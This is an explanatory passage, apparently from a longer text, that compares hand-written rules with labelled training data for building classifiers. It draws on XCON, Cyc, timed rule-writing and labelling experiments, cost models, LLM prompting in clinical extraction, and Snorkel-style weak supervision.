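XCON, also called R1, grew from 750 rules to 6,200 in about seven years. Its owner, the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), let customers choose their components individually. Some orders included incompatible parts or left out essential ones, and the technical editors who checked orders had become a bottleneck. XCON checked and completed the orders and worked out where each component should go in the cabinets.

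In *R1 And Beyond*, DEC employee Polit reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University delivered the 750-rule version of XCON in 1980, and that it could already handle many orders. DEC's engineers needed about a year, and a lot of help from the university, before they could maintain it themselves. By 1984, XCON had 2,500 rules, and DEC had started training maintainers with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

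Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reported that XCON had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year. That is roughly 12 changes per working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily but was getting harder to change, and DEC was writing a successor in a new rule language designed for easier maintenance.

XCON was probably still a bargain. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that XCON configured almost every DEC computer system and saved the company $25 million a year. If each rule change took two working days, which is only a guess, the changes would have kept about 25 people busy full-time and cost DEC far less than it saved. A small shop with a complaints inbox would not save enough to pay for such a team.

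### Cyc

XCON's rules covered one company's products. In 1984, the computer scientist Doug Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down the common sense that people rely on everywhere. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how Cyc's staff searched ordinary texts for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. If someone leads a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", readers know that "its" refers to the horse. If "head" were replaced with "roof", "its" would refer to the barn. So the staff would write that horses have heads and barns have roofs. They then generalised each rule as far as they could, for example from horses to animals, and checked by hand that it was usually true.

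One general rule could save Cyc's staff from writing millions of specific ones. Covering every pair of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing separately, with rules such as "no moose is a mouse", would take on the order of 100 million rules. The staff instead linked Cyc to the standard biological classification and wrote one rule: if neither of two groups is part of the other, assume that they have no members in common.

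The table compares an early estimate of the work with later totals. The early estimate and the 2017 figures come from *Public Knowledge Graphs* (2025), a set of University of Mannheim lecture slides. In the last row, the person-years come from Lenat and Marcus, and the rule count comes from Guinness World Records' *Largest expert system*. The time per rule assumes 2,000 working hours a year.

| | Person-years | Rules | Time per rule |
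|---|---|---|---|
| Early estimate | 350 | 250,000 | 2.8 hours |
| By 2017 | about 1,000 | 21 million | 6 minutes |
| By 2022–2023 | 2,000 | over 30 million | 8 minutes |

The last two rows probably count the work differently, because Lenat and Marcus describe a staff of about 50, who couldn't have put in 1,000 person-years after 2017. By either count, each rule took far less time than planned, but the project wrote about a hundred times as many rules as planned. According to the University of Mannheim slides, the project had cost $120 million by 2017, or $5.70 per rule. That is 300 times the cost of an ImageNet label, but less than half the $14 for a physician's reading of one lung scan in the earlier example.

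More money wouldn't necessarily have made Cyc grow faster. When its developers tried larger teams, total output generally fell, partly because the work became less coherent. ImageNet could use 49,000 workers because each could judge a photograph without knowing what the others had done.

To be usable, Cyc also needed fast ways to draw conclusions from its rules. Its general method was so slow that more than a million queries in a row timed out when they reached it, and the developers eventually turned it off. By then Cyc relied on faster special-purpose methods, which numbered over 1,100 by 2023. If Cyc was too slow in a new application, its developers showed its reasoning to human experts and asked what shortcuts they used to avoid so many steps.

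The company that owned Cyc earned about half its revenue from US government agencies and the rest from businesses, according to MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005). Customers mostly paid to search several databases with a single query. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes later uses, including finding patients for studies at the Cleveland Clinic and searching for insider dealing. Cyc had a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other, and it flagged a possible case of insider dealing after an organizational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other. Such common-sense rules were useful, but each new application still began with interviews of the customer's experts.

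Cyc has had little influence outside the company. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes its reception as lukewarm and suggests this may be because the system is closed to outsiders. Nobody can easily tell how much of the $120 million bought knowledge that other projects could have used.

### How the cost grows

Hutter's model of a memorising learner gives a rough way to compare rules with labels. Covering the k most common cases leaves an error proportional to k^(−a), where a depends on how common the rare cases are. Someone who already knows those cases can cover them with k rules, but the learner needs about k^(1+a) labels because it can cover a case only after an example turns up. With a = 0.43, which roughly matched the learning curves for photographs and speech, 100 cases take 100 rules or about 720 labels,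 and 1,000 cases take 1,000 rules or about 19,500 labels. Halving the error takes five times as many rules or ten times as many labels.

By this comparison alone, rules should become a better choice as cases get rarer. But a rule writer often doesn't think of a rare case until it causes a mistake, and then has to fit a new rule in among the existing ones. The comparison also understates what labels can do, because real models, unlike Hutter's learner, generalize.

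A rule base also needs maintenance, and the work grows with the number of rules. If half the rules change every year and revising a rule takes as long as writing a new one, two years of maintenance takes as much time as writing the original rules. At that rate, a team that can write or revise 3,100 rules a year can keep at most 6,200 up to date, with no time left to add more.

Labels go out of date too. If the shop starts treating questions about late parcels as complaints, many of its old labels become wrong, and it has to relabel those emails and retrain the model. With a rule base, it may only have to edit one rule. DEC could write rules for a new component before anyone had ordered it, much as the helpdesk did for its renamed teams. Updating rules can therefore take less work than relabelling and retraining when a change is easy to state and affects few other rules.

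### When written knowledge is cheap

A rule base costs much less to build when the knowledge is already written down. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, mention payroll programs, which contain codified knowledge of tax and accounting. LIMSWiki's *Expert system* describes a well-known 1986 project that turned the British Nationality Act into a logic program. The Act makes a person born in the United Kingdom a citizen if a parent is a citizen or settled there. That is almost a rule already, so programmers don't have to interview anyone to learn it, though they may still need a lawyer to decide who counts as "settled".

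*Knowledge Acquisition*, a page on computer scientist Tom Gruber's website, argues that the knowledge acquisition bottleneck was the main reason expert systems never became widespread in business. Companies chose databases because tables of facts are far easier to build and maintain. For example, a hospital with a list of drugs that doctors shouldn't prescribe together may only need to put the list in a database.

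Rules can also be worth writing by hand when someone has to be able to inspect a decision. Cyc can list every step of an argument and the source of every rule it used. Lenat and Marcus regard this as a major advantage over language models, but acknowledge that a long logical argument can still go wrong when its rules are only usually true. If an argument depends on 100 independent rules that each hold 99% of the time, all of them hold together only 37% of the time. An inspector can see which rules to question, but still has to know enough to find the false one.

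### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher, made the best-known argument against building knowledge in by hand in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. According to Sutton, researchers repeatedly put their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first, but progress then levelled off and more general methods that could use more computing power overtook them. In chess, programs that searched huge numbers of moves beat those that relied on human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton attributed this to the steadily falling price of computation. Far more of it becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, while human knowledge grows much more slowly.

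The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that learning systems only move the human work elsewhere. People design the networks, including the assumptions built into convolutional ones, and must assemble enormous datasets to teach what a person can learn from a few examples. Brooks thought a fair comparison should count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity, computing and energy.

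The vision transformers described earlier partly support both Sutton and Brooks. They overtook convolutional networks, as Sutton would expect, but only with far more training images than most projects have. Pretraining has since weakened Brooks's point about datasets, because much of the data no longer needs labels, though people still had to write the text and take the photographs.

Sutton's argument is also about research over decades, while a company has to decide what to build this year. XCON saved DEC money when no learning system could do the job, and those savings were real even if a later method would have been better. Sutton's warning fits Cyc much better, because Cyc was meant to gain value over several decades, and during that time cheaper computation changed which methods it had to compete with. In 2023, Lenat and Marcus listed simple questions that ChatGPT got wrong, such as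 whether Romeo dies during *Romeo and Juliet*. Today's chat models answer such questions easily, without hand-written rules.

### Rules drafted by language models

Those same models can now draft rules. In *Ontology Generation using Large Language Models* (2025), Lippolis and colleagues used language models to write ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the kinds of things in a field and how they are related. The models worked from descriptions of users' needs and questions the finished ontology should be able to answer. With the better of two prompting methods, OpenAI's o1-preview, since surpassed by newer models, produced better drafts than novice engineers did. But some mistakes were common, and quality varied between drafts.

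A language model could have done much of the knowledge engineer's work in developing MYCIN. It probably wouldn't have misread a two-condition rule, as TEIRESIAS did, and it could have suggested rules from textbooks before anyone interviewed a physician. A program can also rerun old cases and look for contradictions. But none of this shows that a new rule is true, or that it covers something experts know but have never written down. Checking therefore becomes more of the bottleneck. It is easiest when a rule is drafted from a statute, because the reviewer can compare the rule with the text.

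If a language model drafted all 30 million of Cyc's rules for free and a reviewer spent one minute checking each, the review would take 500,000 hours, or 250 person-years. That is an eighth of the work that went into Cyc, but still far too much for most projects, and it doesn't include the time needed to resolve conflicts between rules.

The shop would need far fewer rules and could test the finished sorter as a whole. That would take about 860 labelled emails, the same number as testing a learned sorter. If the shop kept revising the rules to fix mistakes on those emails, it would need new labelled emails for the final test.

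## Rule writing and labelling compared at equal human effort

Suppose the shop can spare one employee for three hours to build its complaints sorter. The employee could write rules or label old emails for a program to learn from. Knowing what each rule or label costs isn't enough to choose between them, because one rule may add more accuracy than many labels. The best evidence comes from a few experiments that timed people doing both jobs.

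### Bracketing noun phrases

The closest comparison used the task of marking every noun phrase that contains no smaller one, a basic step in analysing sentences. In "The man ran", that phrase is "The man". "New York Friday" contains two, "New York" and "Friday".

In *Man vs. Machine*, Brill and Ngai (1999) set this task as homework for 11 students. The students received 25,000 words of newspaper text with the phrases already marked and wrote rules to reproduce the marks. One rule bracketed any determiner, such as "the", followed by any number of adjectives and at least one noun, if a verb came next. After each change, the students could run their rules on the text and see the mistakes in colour. They each spent about six hours on average and wrote between 16 and 61 rules. Brill and Ngai compared them with a program that learned its own list of rules from the same text.

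On new text, the students' rules had F-measures between 80.6% and 88.4%, and the program's had 89.0%. Brill and Ngai concluded that people with almost no training could come close to the best learning program for about $40 of labour. But the $40 doesn't include labelling the 25,000 words, which both the students and the program needed. Labelling them would take roughly six hours at the speed of the annotators in the next experiment. By that estimate, each student's rules took about twelve hours of human work, compared with about six for the program's.

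The students did worse than the program mainly on rare phrases. For sequences of parts of speech that appeared at least six times in the training text, the best three students found 93.5% of the phrases and the program found 93.7%. For rarer sequences, the students found 54.8% and the program 62.8%. The frequencies of these sequences roughly follow Zipf's law, so a large share of the remaining mistakes needed rules that would each fix only one or two cases. Given 200,000 words, the program learned 500 rules, more than any student was willing or able to write, and reached 92.0%. In reports of share prices, the program merged two numbers separated by "to" into a single phrase, a mistake that a person would find silly and that the students avoided.

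Ngai and Yarowsky (2000), in *Rule Writing or Annotation*, also counted labelling time. Both groups started with the same 100 correctly marked sentences as the gold standard.

Seven graduate students in computer science did the labelling. They practised for about 15 minutes, seeing the correct answer after each sentence, and then labelled ten batches of 50 sentences. Each batch contained the sentences on which three versions of the learner disagreed most, a form of active learning that roughly halved the amount of labelled text needed in a simulation. A batch took 17 minutes on average, so the whole job took about three hours.

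Another 17 computer science students spent an average of five hours writing rules. The software saved every change, so Ngai and Yarowsky could reconstruct how good each rule list was at any point. They compared all seven annotators with only the six best rule writers. Those six were all native English speakers, while two of the annotators weren't.

Labelling did better despite these advantages for the rule writers. After 100 minutes, its lead was statistically significant at P < 0.02, which means that a gap this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time if the two methods were equally good. The lead remained significant at P < 0.05 for at least two and a half hours. After that, the rule writers' results varied too much for a firm conclusion, although the annotators' average stayed ahead. Labelling led early partly because the learner could train on the 100 sentences immediately,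 while the rule writers were still studying them.

The annotators' accuracy seemed to limit the learned systems. When the annotators labelled another 100 sentences, their F-measures against the gold standard ranged from 84% to 93%, and each system scored close to the person who had trained it. Ngai and Yarowsky treated the annotators' scores as an upper limit, but a learner can exceed that limit by averaging out random errors.

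They also converted the comparison into money:

cost = D + 100x + T × (w + c)

D is the cost of the software, x the price of one gold-standard sentence, T the hours worked, w the hourly wage and c the hourly cost of computing. They set w at $12 for both jobs and c at $0.24 for labelling and $0.12 for rule writing. Three hours therefore cost $36.72 for labelling and $36.36 for rules, plus D and 100x, which they assumed were about the same for both. With equal wages, comparing costs is effectively the same as comparing hours. In practice, rule writers would probably earn more, because they need to understand both the language and how rules interact.

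The learner in this experiment was the same program that Brill and Ngai had used, not a deep network. Both methods therefore produced a list of rules, and the experiment tested whether people should write the list themselves or label examples for a program to write it. A deep network without pretraining might have done poorly with only 600 labelled sentences. But anyone could use those sentences to fine-tune a pretrained network today, whereas the students' rules won't improve unless someone revises them.

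### Describing one's own judgement

People may also be bad at stating rules for decisions they make easily. Ben-David and Mandel (1995), in *Classification Accuracy*, asked business students to grade 100 imaginary lecturers, each described by four attributes, such as the ability to interest students. The students then tried to write rules that would reproduce their own grades. Of the 39 who did the grading, only 14 finished the rules to their satisfaction. Most of those 14 took less than 20 minutes to grade the lecturers and over an hour to write the rules.

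Ben-David and Mandel trained a neural network on 70% of each student's grades and tested it on the rest. On a five-point scale, the average squared error was 0.32 for the networks and 1.27 for the rules, and the network's error was lower for all 14 students. Giving every lecturer the average grade would also have been more accurate than the rules, with an error of about 1.

The students couldn't test and improve their rules, as experts do when they build a rule base. A finished expert system is harder to beat. *Accuracy of machine learning models versus "hand crafted" expert systems* (Ben-David and Frank, 2009) compared a real credit-scoring expert system with dozens of learned models. Most of the models were not significantly more accurate than the expert system, and none were when the task was to choose a category, which Ben-David and Frank considered the more appropriate test. They did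 not compare the hours of work that went into the expert system and the models.

### Finding facts in text

Rules have done better at relation extraction, which means finding pairs of things related in a certain way, such as a drug and the disease it treats.

In *Extreme Extraction*, Freedman, Ramshaw and colleagues (2011) gave themselves a week to build extractors for five medical relations. They spent under 50 hours in total, but only five of those on writing rules, an hour for each relation. They spent the most time, 20 hours, on working out when phrases like "the drug" referred to something named earlier. They also spent six hours labelling 1,064 sentences to train a program that recognises drugs and diseases. The rules relied on this program, so they still depended on labels.

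The competing system learned patterns by bootstrapping. It started from about 20 known pairs per relation, found sentences mentioning both members of a pair, turned the wording between them into patterns, and used the patterns to find more pairs. On 60 questions about 10,000 documents, the handwritten rules had an F-measure of 46% and the learned patterns 28%. The learned patterns made fewer mistakes but found 17% of the answers, compared with 42% for the rules. Combining the two raised the F-measure to 51%.

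Freedman and colleagues didn't train a relation extractor on a large set of labelled sentences, so their result can't show how one would have performed. The learned system they tested had only its few starting pairs and some human checking. Later accounts still describe the result as a victory over systems trained on manual labels. Hoffmann, Zettlemoyer and Weld (2015), for example, write in *Extreme Extraction* that the rule-based extractors outperformed ones learned with manual supervision and took less effort once labelling was counted.

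Hoffmann and colleagues compared rule writing with labelling on four relations: who attended which school, who founded which organisation, who killed whom and who married whom. An expert had one hour per relation to write rules with the team's tool, InstaRead. Four hired annotators also had one hour per relation to find and mark examples for a conventional learning program. A random half of 1.8 million New York Times articles was used for development and the other half for testing.

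The table shows roughly how many correct facts each method found. Each estimate is the number of facts returned multiplied by the precision, shown in brackets, which is the share that were correct in a sample of 100.

| Relation | Rules, 1 hour | Labels, 1 hour | Labels, 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended school | 52,300 (100%) | 3,000 (12%) | 6,200 (12%) |
| Founded | 18,900 (91%) | 2,300 (100%) | 7,300 (97%) |
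| Killed | 4,300 (90%) | none | none (0%) |
| Married | 57,400 (90%) | 3,500 (44%) | 8,500 (34%) |

The last column combines the labels of all four annotators. A very rough extrapolation from the results at one and four hours suggests that labelling would match the rules after about 12 hours for founders, 80 for marriages and 250 for schools. Even then, most of the schools and marriages returned would be wrong.

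### Explaining the reversal

Rare positive examples probably account for part of the difference. Almost every sentence contains several noun phrases, so someone who labels 50 sentences supplies hundreds of examples, but few sentences report that one named person killed another. Hoffmann and colleagues' annotators found 36 examples of killings an hour, compared with 52 to 79 for the other relations. Two annotators who read the articles in order found 19 and 51 examples an hour across the four relations, while the two who searched for keywords found 77 and 89. The expert wrote 141 rules for killings in an hour, more than for any other relation.

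Brill and Ngai's students easily found noun phrases but missed unusual forms of them. Rule writers do better than labellers when a whole category is rare but easy to describe, and worse when a common category takes many rare forms. Freedman and colleagues' rules also found only 13% of the answers about side effects and 17% of those about when drugs would reach the market.

Annotators found 68 examples an hour for schools, so rarity doesn't explain why 88% of what the program returned was wrong. This was probably because the annotators marked only positive examples, and the program used random pairs of names as negative ones, which seldom resemble near misses. The expert saw each rule's false matches at once. For example, a rule that finds founders by looking for "built" works for someone who built a first company, but also matches someone who built an existing company into a strong competitor.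 Excluding "built … into" fixes this. Annotators could have supplied the same information by labelling the program's mistakes.

Better tools also helped whichever side had them. Ngai and Yarowsky's annotators used a program that chose the most informative sentences, while their rule writers had little more than a pattern language and 100 sentences to test it on. In Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, the expert writing rules had the better tool. InstaRead suggested rules based on those already written and tested them on the whole development collection, with a typical query taking 74 milliseconds. The expert produced 84% of the extracted facts while using the suggestions, but used that feature first in the hour, when the easiest facts were still available. In a separate trial, four undergraduates without a background in language processing used InstaRead to build 27 extractors with a median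 precision of 94%. Non-experts can clearly use the tool, but nobody spent the same time labelling examples for those relations.

Reusable language components are a weaker explanation. InstaRead's rules could refer to grammatical subjects, objects and names because existing programs, trained on text that other people had labelled, had already identified them. This helps to explain how one hour of rule writing could achieve so much. But the learning program also used features based on grammatical analysis, so these components can't be the main reason it did worse. Only InstaRead had a component that generated up to 182 combinations of tense, voice and person for a verb, but the expert produced only 2.6% of the extracted facts while using it.

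Each of these experiments changed more than one condition at once. The rule writers also differed between experiments, with students writing the rules for noun phrases and an expert who knew the tool writing them for news articles.

### A break-even calculation

A simple model can show when labels become too expensive. All its numbers are invented. Suppose the error after m labels is m^(−0.35), a slope at the steep end of most of the exponents that Hestness and colleagues measured. The number of labels needed for an error e is then:

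m = e^(−1/0.35)

That comes to about 720 labels for 10% error and 5,200 for 5%. Suppose also that a label costs $0.08 for a quick judgement by a crowd worker or $5 for a few minutes of an expert's time. The alternative is a rule set that costs $5,000.

| Target error | Labels needed | Cost at $0.08 each | Cost at $5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | $8 | $500 |
| 10% | 720 | $58 | $3,600 |
| 5% | 5,200 | $420 | $26,000 |
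| 2% | 71,000 | $5,700 | $357,000 |
| 1% | 518,000 | $41,000 | $2.6 million |

Spending $5,000 on labels would achieve an error of 2.1% if the labels are cheap and 8.9% if they are expensive. If the rule set can reach the target error, labels are the better buy only when the target is above the figure for that type of label.

A fixed price for rules is generous to them, because a rule set that reaches 2% error will normally cost more than one that reaches 10%. The earlier comparison based on Hutter's model gives a rough way to allow for this. With this slope, one rule replaces 1/e labels, or 10 labels at 10% error and 20 at 5%. Rules are therefore cheaper when:

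price of a rule < price of a label / e

The model needs 72 rules for 10% error, so if that set costs $5,000, each rule costs about $69. If each label costs $5, rules become cheaper than labels once the target error rate is below about 7.2%. At 5% error, the rules would cost about $18,000 and the labels $26,000. If each label costs $0.08, the target would have to be below about 0.12%. This comparison still assumes that rule writers can think of the rare cases, which Brill and Ngai's students often failed to do, and it leaves out the cost of maintaining the rules.

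Labels effectively cost more when positive examples are rare. If only one example in 100 is positive and the learner gains almost nothing from the negatives, each useful label costs $8 at $0.08 per label, and rules become attractive for a target error of about 12% or lower. Pretraining reduces the number of labels needed. If it halves the error at every number of labels, reaching 5% error takes 720 labels instead of 5,200. At $5 each, those labels cost $3,600, less than even the original $5,000 rule set.

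Testing costs the same for both methods. The 860 labels in the shop's test set would cost $69 at the lower price and $4,300 at the higher one. Someone who chooses rules because labels cost $5 each may still spend almost as much on test labels as on the rules.

### How companies and hospitals choose

Companies kept choosing rules long after most researchers had moved to learning. In *Rule-based Information Extraction is Dead! Long Live Rule-based Information Extraction Systems!*, Chiticariu, Li and Reiss (2013) looked at 177 research papers on finding names and similar items in text. Only six (3.5%) used rules alone. Of 41 commercial products for the same purpose, 45% used rules alone, 22% combined rules with learning and 33% used learning alone. Among large vendors, 67% used only rules.

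Chiticariu and colleagues thought that researchers and companies counted costs differently. Researchers compare scores on a dataset that already has labels, while a company may have no labels and may keep changing what it wants. Rules are easier to adapt, for example when a customer decides that a person's name shouldn't include "Mr". They also argued that research papers left out much of the work of machine learning, such as defining the task precisely and designing features. All three worked at IBM, which sold a rule-based product. Their survey shows what companies sold in 2013, but it doesn't show which method was cheaper, because they didn't measure the hours that either one took.

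A project may also have too little data for deep learning to work at all. Researchers working for the US Navy's training-systems centre first used a deep network to recognise behaviour from sequences of events, but they didn't have enough data, so they later rebuilt the system around a more knowledge-driven method of matching sequences.

*Development of the user-friendly decision aid Rule-based Evaluation and Support Tool (REST)* (Bazin, Tannier and colleagues, 2025) suggests choosing between rules and machine learning separately for each piece of information in medical records, with rules as the default. An expert highlights relevant passages in a small sample of records and groups them by wording. REST then checks whether there are enough highlighted passages, whether their wording is uniform enough, whether the groups cover at least 75% of the passages, and whether at least 75% of the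 text the groups match is relevant. If any condition fails, the project should consider machine learning.

Smoking status passed because three groups of expressions covered every highlighted passage. Physical signs of disease failed because even the best four groups covered only about 7% each. A senior and a junior cancer specialist tried the checklist on 12 kinds of information and agreed on 11. It took them 142 and 130 minutes. Their agreement shows that people can apply the checklist consistently, but nobody went on to build both kinds of system to test whether it picks the cheaper or more accurate one.

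### Rules, fine-tuning and prompting since 2025

Prompting a language model has become a third option. In *Automating clinical phenotyping using natural language processing*, Schmidt, Ibing and colleagues (2026) compared rules with GPT-4 for finding complications of Crohn's disease, a chronic bowel disease, in medical text. On individual notes, the rules had an F-measure of 92% and GPT-4 had 90%. In classifying patients from all of their notes, the rules had 58% and GPT-4 had 66%. The prompt consisted of slightly shortened annotation guidelines from an earlier study and three examples. The rules combined several kinds of pattern matching with a separate check for negation. Both methods needed labelled notes for development and testing.

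If the shop's employee could write a similar prompt in half an hour, they would have two and a half hours left to label test emails. At half a minute each, they could label 300, enough to measure an accuracy of around 90% to within about 3.4 percentage points.

Rules can still outperform a trained network when positive examples are scarce. *A Sentence Classification–Based Medical Status Extraction Pipeline for Electronic Health Records* (Dong, Delange and colleagues, 2026) compares rules, a fine-tuned pretrained network and a prompted language model on six conditions, using 12,119 labelled sentences from a French hospital. The fine-tuned network did best overall, with average F-measures above 94% for five of the conditions. For the sixth, a family history of cancer, one of the possible answers had very few examples, and the network scored 73% while the rules scored 94%. However, the annotators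 worked from labels suggested by rules, which may have slightly inflated the rules' scores.

Those suggestions also made labelling fast. Annotators needed 1.2 to 2.9 seconds per sentence, so 12,119 sentences would take four to ten hours. Building a system took at least eight hours, including every other step. Labelling whole sentences was quicker than marking the exact words that named a condition, which took 7.8 to 16.5 seconds per sentence in other systems.

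Learned models have an advantage over rules when wording varies. *What Are the Facts?* (2025), a project on court opinions, began with rules, but its developers found they could hardly list every word and combination a judge might use. They added a language model, which also did poorly until they gave it a detailed prompt describing how the opinions were structured. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information* (2026), language models did much better than rules on Japanese clinical notes when the wording varied. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a few examples, had an average F-measure of 87.5%, and a smaller model fine-tuned on 500 labelled notes had 90.6%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 500 labels may have added little accuracy, but they made it possible to keep patients' records inside the hospital.

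Labels can also improve a prompt. In *Automated extraction of fluoropyrimidine treatment and treatment-related toxicities from clinical notes* (2026), a small language model with no examples in its prompt scored 73% on heart failure, while a fine-tuned network scored 85%. With a prompt based on an analysis of earlier errors, the same language model had the best overall results, including 96.5% for side effects as a whole. All the language models in these comparisons are well behind today's, so prompting would probably do better now.

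Using rules and a model together can save more time than using either alone. *An Experimental Evaluation of Integrating Machine Learning with Knowledge Acquisition* (Webb, Wells and Zheng, 1999) reported that combining experts' knowledge with machine learning could improve accuracy and shorten development. *Who labels best?* (2026) compared ways of extracting information from CT reports on blood clots in the lungs. Rules alone had an F-measure of 81%, eight radiologists 92% and the best language models 98%. The radiologists needed 32.8 hours for the whole collection, and the language models typically took five to eight hours. Running the rules first and sending only their failures to a language model took one hour and got 99.8% of the labels right. The reports followed a fixed template, which made it unusually easy to tell when a rule had failed.

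A language model can also write the rules. *Scout* (2026) describes a system that generates rules from a sample of documents and then applies them to the whole collection, so the savings grow with the number of documents. *RuleChef* (2026) describes a system that produces rules people can edit, though its results come from single runs with one family of language models.

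## Using rules to produce labels

A rule can label old examples, and a model trained on those labels can then judge new cases by itself. This is a form of weak supervision, or training on cheap, imperfect labels from rules or other indirect sources. Preoțiuc-Pietro and colleagues did something similar when they treated every tweet with a hashtag such as #badservice as a complaint. The rule can't identify complaints that lack these hashtags, but a model trained on the labelled tweets can learn other wording that complaints share.

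### Labels from a database

Distant supervision uses a database of known facts to label sentences. *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data* (Mintz, Bills and colleagues, 2009) used Freebase, a public database, to train a program that finds facts in text. If Freebase listed two names under a relation and both appeared in a Wikipedia sentence, the sentence became a training example for that relation. For instance, if Freebase listed Richmond as a place in Virginia, a sentence containing "Richmond, the capital of Virginia" would become an example of one place containing another.

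The method could use 1.8 million known facts about 102 relations, while the standard hand-labelled collection had about 17,000 examples. The trained program extracted 10,000 facts with a precision of 67.6%.

The typical error is a sentence that mentions both names but doesn't state the relation. Mintz and colleagues give the example "Henry's Edict of Nantes helped the Protestants of France", which would be labelled as an example of one place containing another. An odd phrase like this does little harm because it seldom recurs, but errors that follow a pattern are worse. Many people die in the city where they were born, so sentences about deaths will often be labelled as examples of birthplaces.

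Riedel, Yao and McCallum argue in *Modeling Relations and Their Mentions without Labeled Text* that the problem is greatest when the database has no direct connection to the text. Freebase matched Wikipedia well because it took much of its data from there. When the text came from the New York Times, up to 31% of the matched sentences were false examples. Sentences can also be wrongly labelled as negative examples, because no database is complete and a sentence may state a true fact that the database lacks.

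### Combining many imperfect rules

A database is only one possible source of labels. Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*, proposed combining it with any other rules people can think of. Each rule becomes a labelling function, a short program that labels some examples and abstains on the rest. Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017), in *Snorkel*, describe software that does this in five steps:

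1. People write the labelling functions.
2. The software runs every function on a large set of unlabelled examples and records the votes.
3. It estimates how accurate each function is from how often the functions agree and disagree.
4. It combines the votes on each example into a probability.
5. A model trains on the examples, with these probabilities as the labels.

Suppose a customer writes to the shop, "Thank you for the quick reply. When will my necklace arrive?", and the necklace is a week late. The shop has three functions, and to keep the arithmetic simple, all three vote on every email. Their accuracies are invented.

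| Labelling function | Vote on this email | Accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Complaint" if the order is late, otherwise "other" | Complaint | 90% | 2.20 |
| "Other" if the email contains "thank", otherwise "complaint" | Other | 70% | 0.85 |
| "Other" if the email contains a question mark, otherwise "complaint" | Other | 60% | 0.41 |

A simple majority would label the email "other". But the first function is much more reliable than the other two, so its vote should count for more. If complaints and other emails are equally common, the right weight for a function with accuracy α is:

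weight = ln(α / (1 − α))

A function that is right half the time has a weight of zero. The software adds the weights of the votes for "complaint" and subtracts the weights of the votes for "other", which gives 2.20 − 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.94. A function that abstains adds nothing. The formula used in logistic regression converts this score into a probability of 0.72. In training, the email counts as 72% a complaint, so a doubtful label affects the model less than a certain one.

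Three functions are enough to find the accuracies without any correct labels. Suppose the first two agree on 66% of emails, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 54%. Subtracting the rate of disagreement from the rate of agreement gives 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. If the functions make their errors independently, each of these numbers is the product of two functions' values of 2α − 1, where α is a function's accuracy. Multiplying the two numbers that involve the first function and dividing by the third gives 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08 = 0.64. The square root is 0.8, so the first function's accuracy is 90%. Snorkel instead searches for the accuracies that make all the observed votes most likely, but it relies on the same information. Both methods require the assumption that the functions are right more often than wrong, because −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64.

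### When functions share an error

The calculation assumes that the functions make mistakes independently of one another, both among complaints and among other emails. People often write functions that break this assumption, such as two searches for nearly the same phrase. If the shop adds two more versions of the "thank" function, the calculation counts the same polite wording three times, and the probability that the necklace email is a complaint falls from 0.72 to 0.32.

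The estimated accuracies can also be wrong. Ratner and colleagues give an extreme example in the Snorkel paper. Five functions always vote the same way and are right half the time, while five others are independent and right 99% of the time. Software that assumes all ten are independent will estimate that the first five are perfect and the other five are no better than chance, because the first five never disagree.

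Snorkel looks for pairs of labelling functions whose votes are more closely linked than their accuracies would explain, and adjusts for the link. According to *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (2025), some methods still assume the functions are independent, while others model the links. But if all the functions make the same mistakes, their votes won't reveal this, and someone has to label some examples by hand to find out.

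Estimated weights don't always help, even when the functions are reasonably independent. They improved Snorkel's final models by an average of 5.8% compared with giving every function the same weight. But on three newer tasks, discussed below, a majority vote did at least as well as Snorkel's weights in 14 of 15 comparisons. When most examples receive only one vote, there are few conflicting votes for the weights to resolve.

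### What the trained model adds

The shop could skip training a model and use the weighted votes as its sorter. Training a model is worthwhile when the functions abstain on many examples. One of Snorkel's tests was to find sentences in which a chemical causes a disease. All 33 functions abstained on a sentence about a muscle disease that appeared as weakness after a patient received magnesium, but the network correctly identified it as a match.

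The table shows F-measures on three of the tasks that Ratner and colleagues tested. No hand-labelled training set was available for the first.

| Task | Distant supervision alone | Combined votes | Network trained on the votes | Network trained on hand labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactions | 17.6% | 33.8% | 54.1% | not available |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 29.4% | 38.5% | 45.3% | 47.3% |
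| Married couples in the news | 15.4% | 57.4% | 54.2% | 54.2% |

The network was slightly worse than the votes it learned from at identifying married couples. It improved on the votes most for chemical reactions, where the functions had found only 22% of the answers and the network found 39%.

Ratner and colleagues also tested whether writing functions is a better use of time than labelling by hand. Fifteen biomedical researchers attended a workshop, and 14 of them wrote functions to find married couples. The first day lasted seven hours, including 2.5 hours for writing functions. Ratner and colleagues also trained models on the number of labels that crowd workers could produce in seven hours, at 10 seconds per label. The researchers' models averaged an F-measure of 30.4%, compared with 20.9% for the models trained on hand labels. Eight of the researchers' models matched or beat the models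 trained on hand labels.

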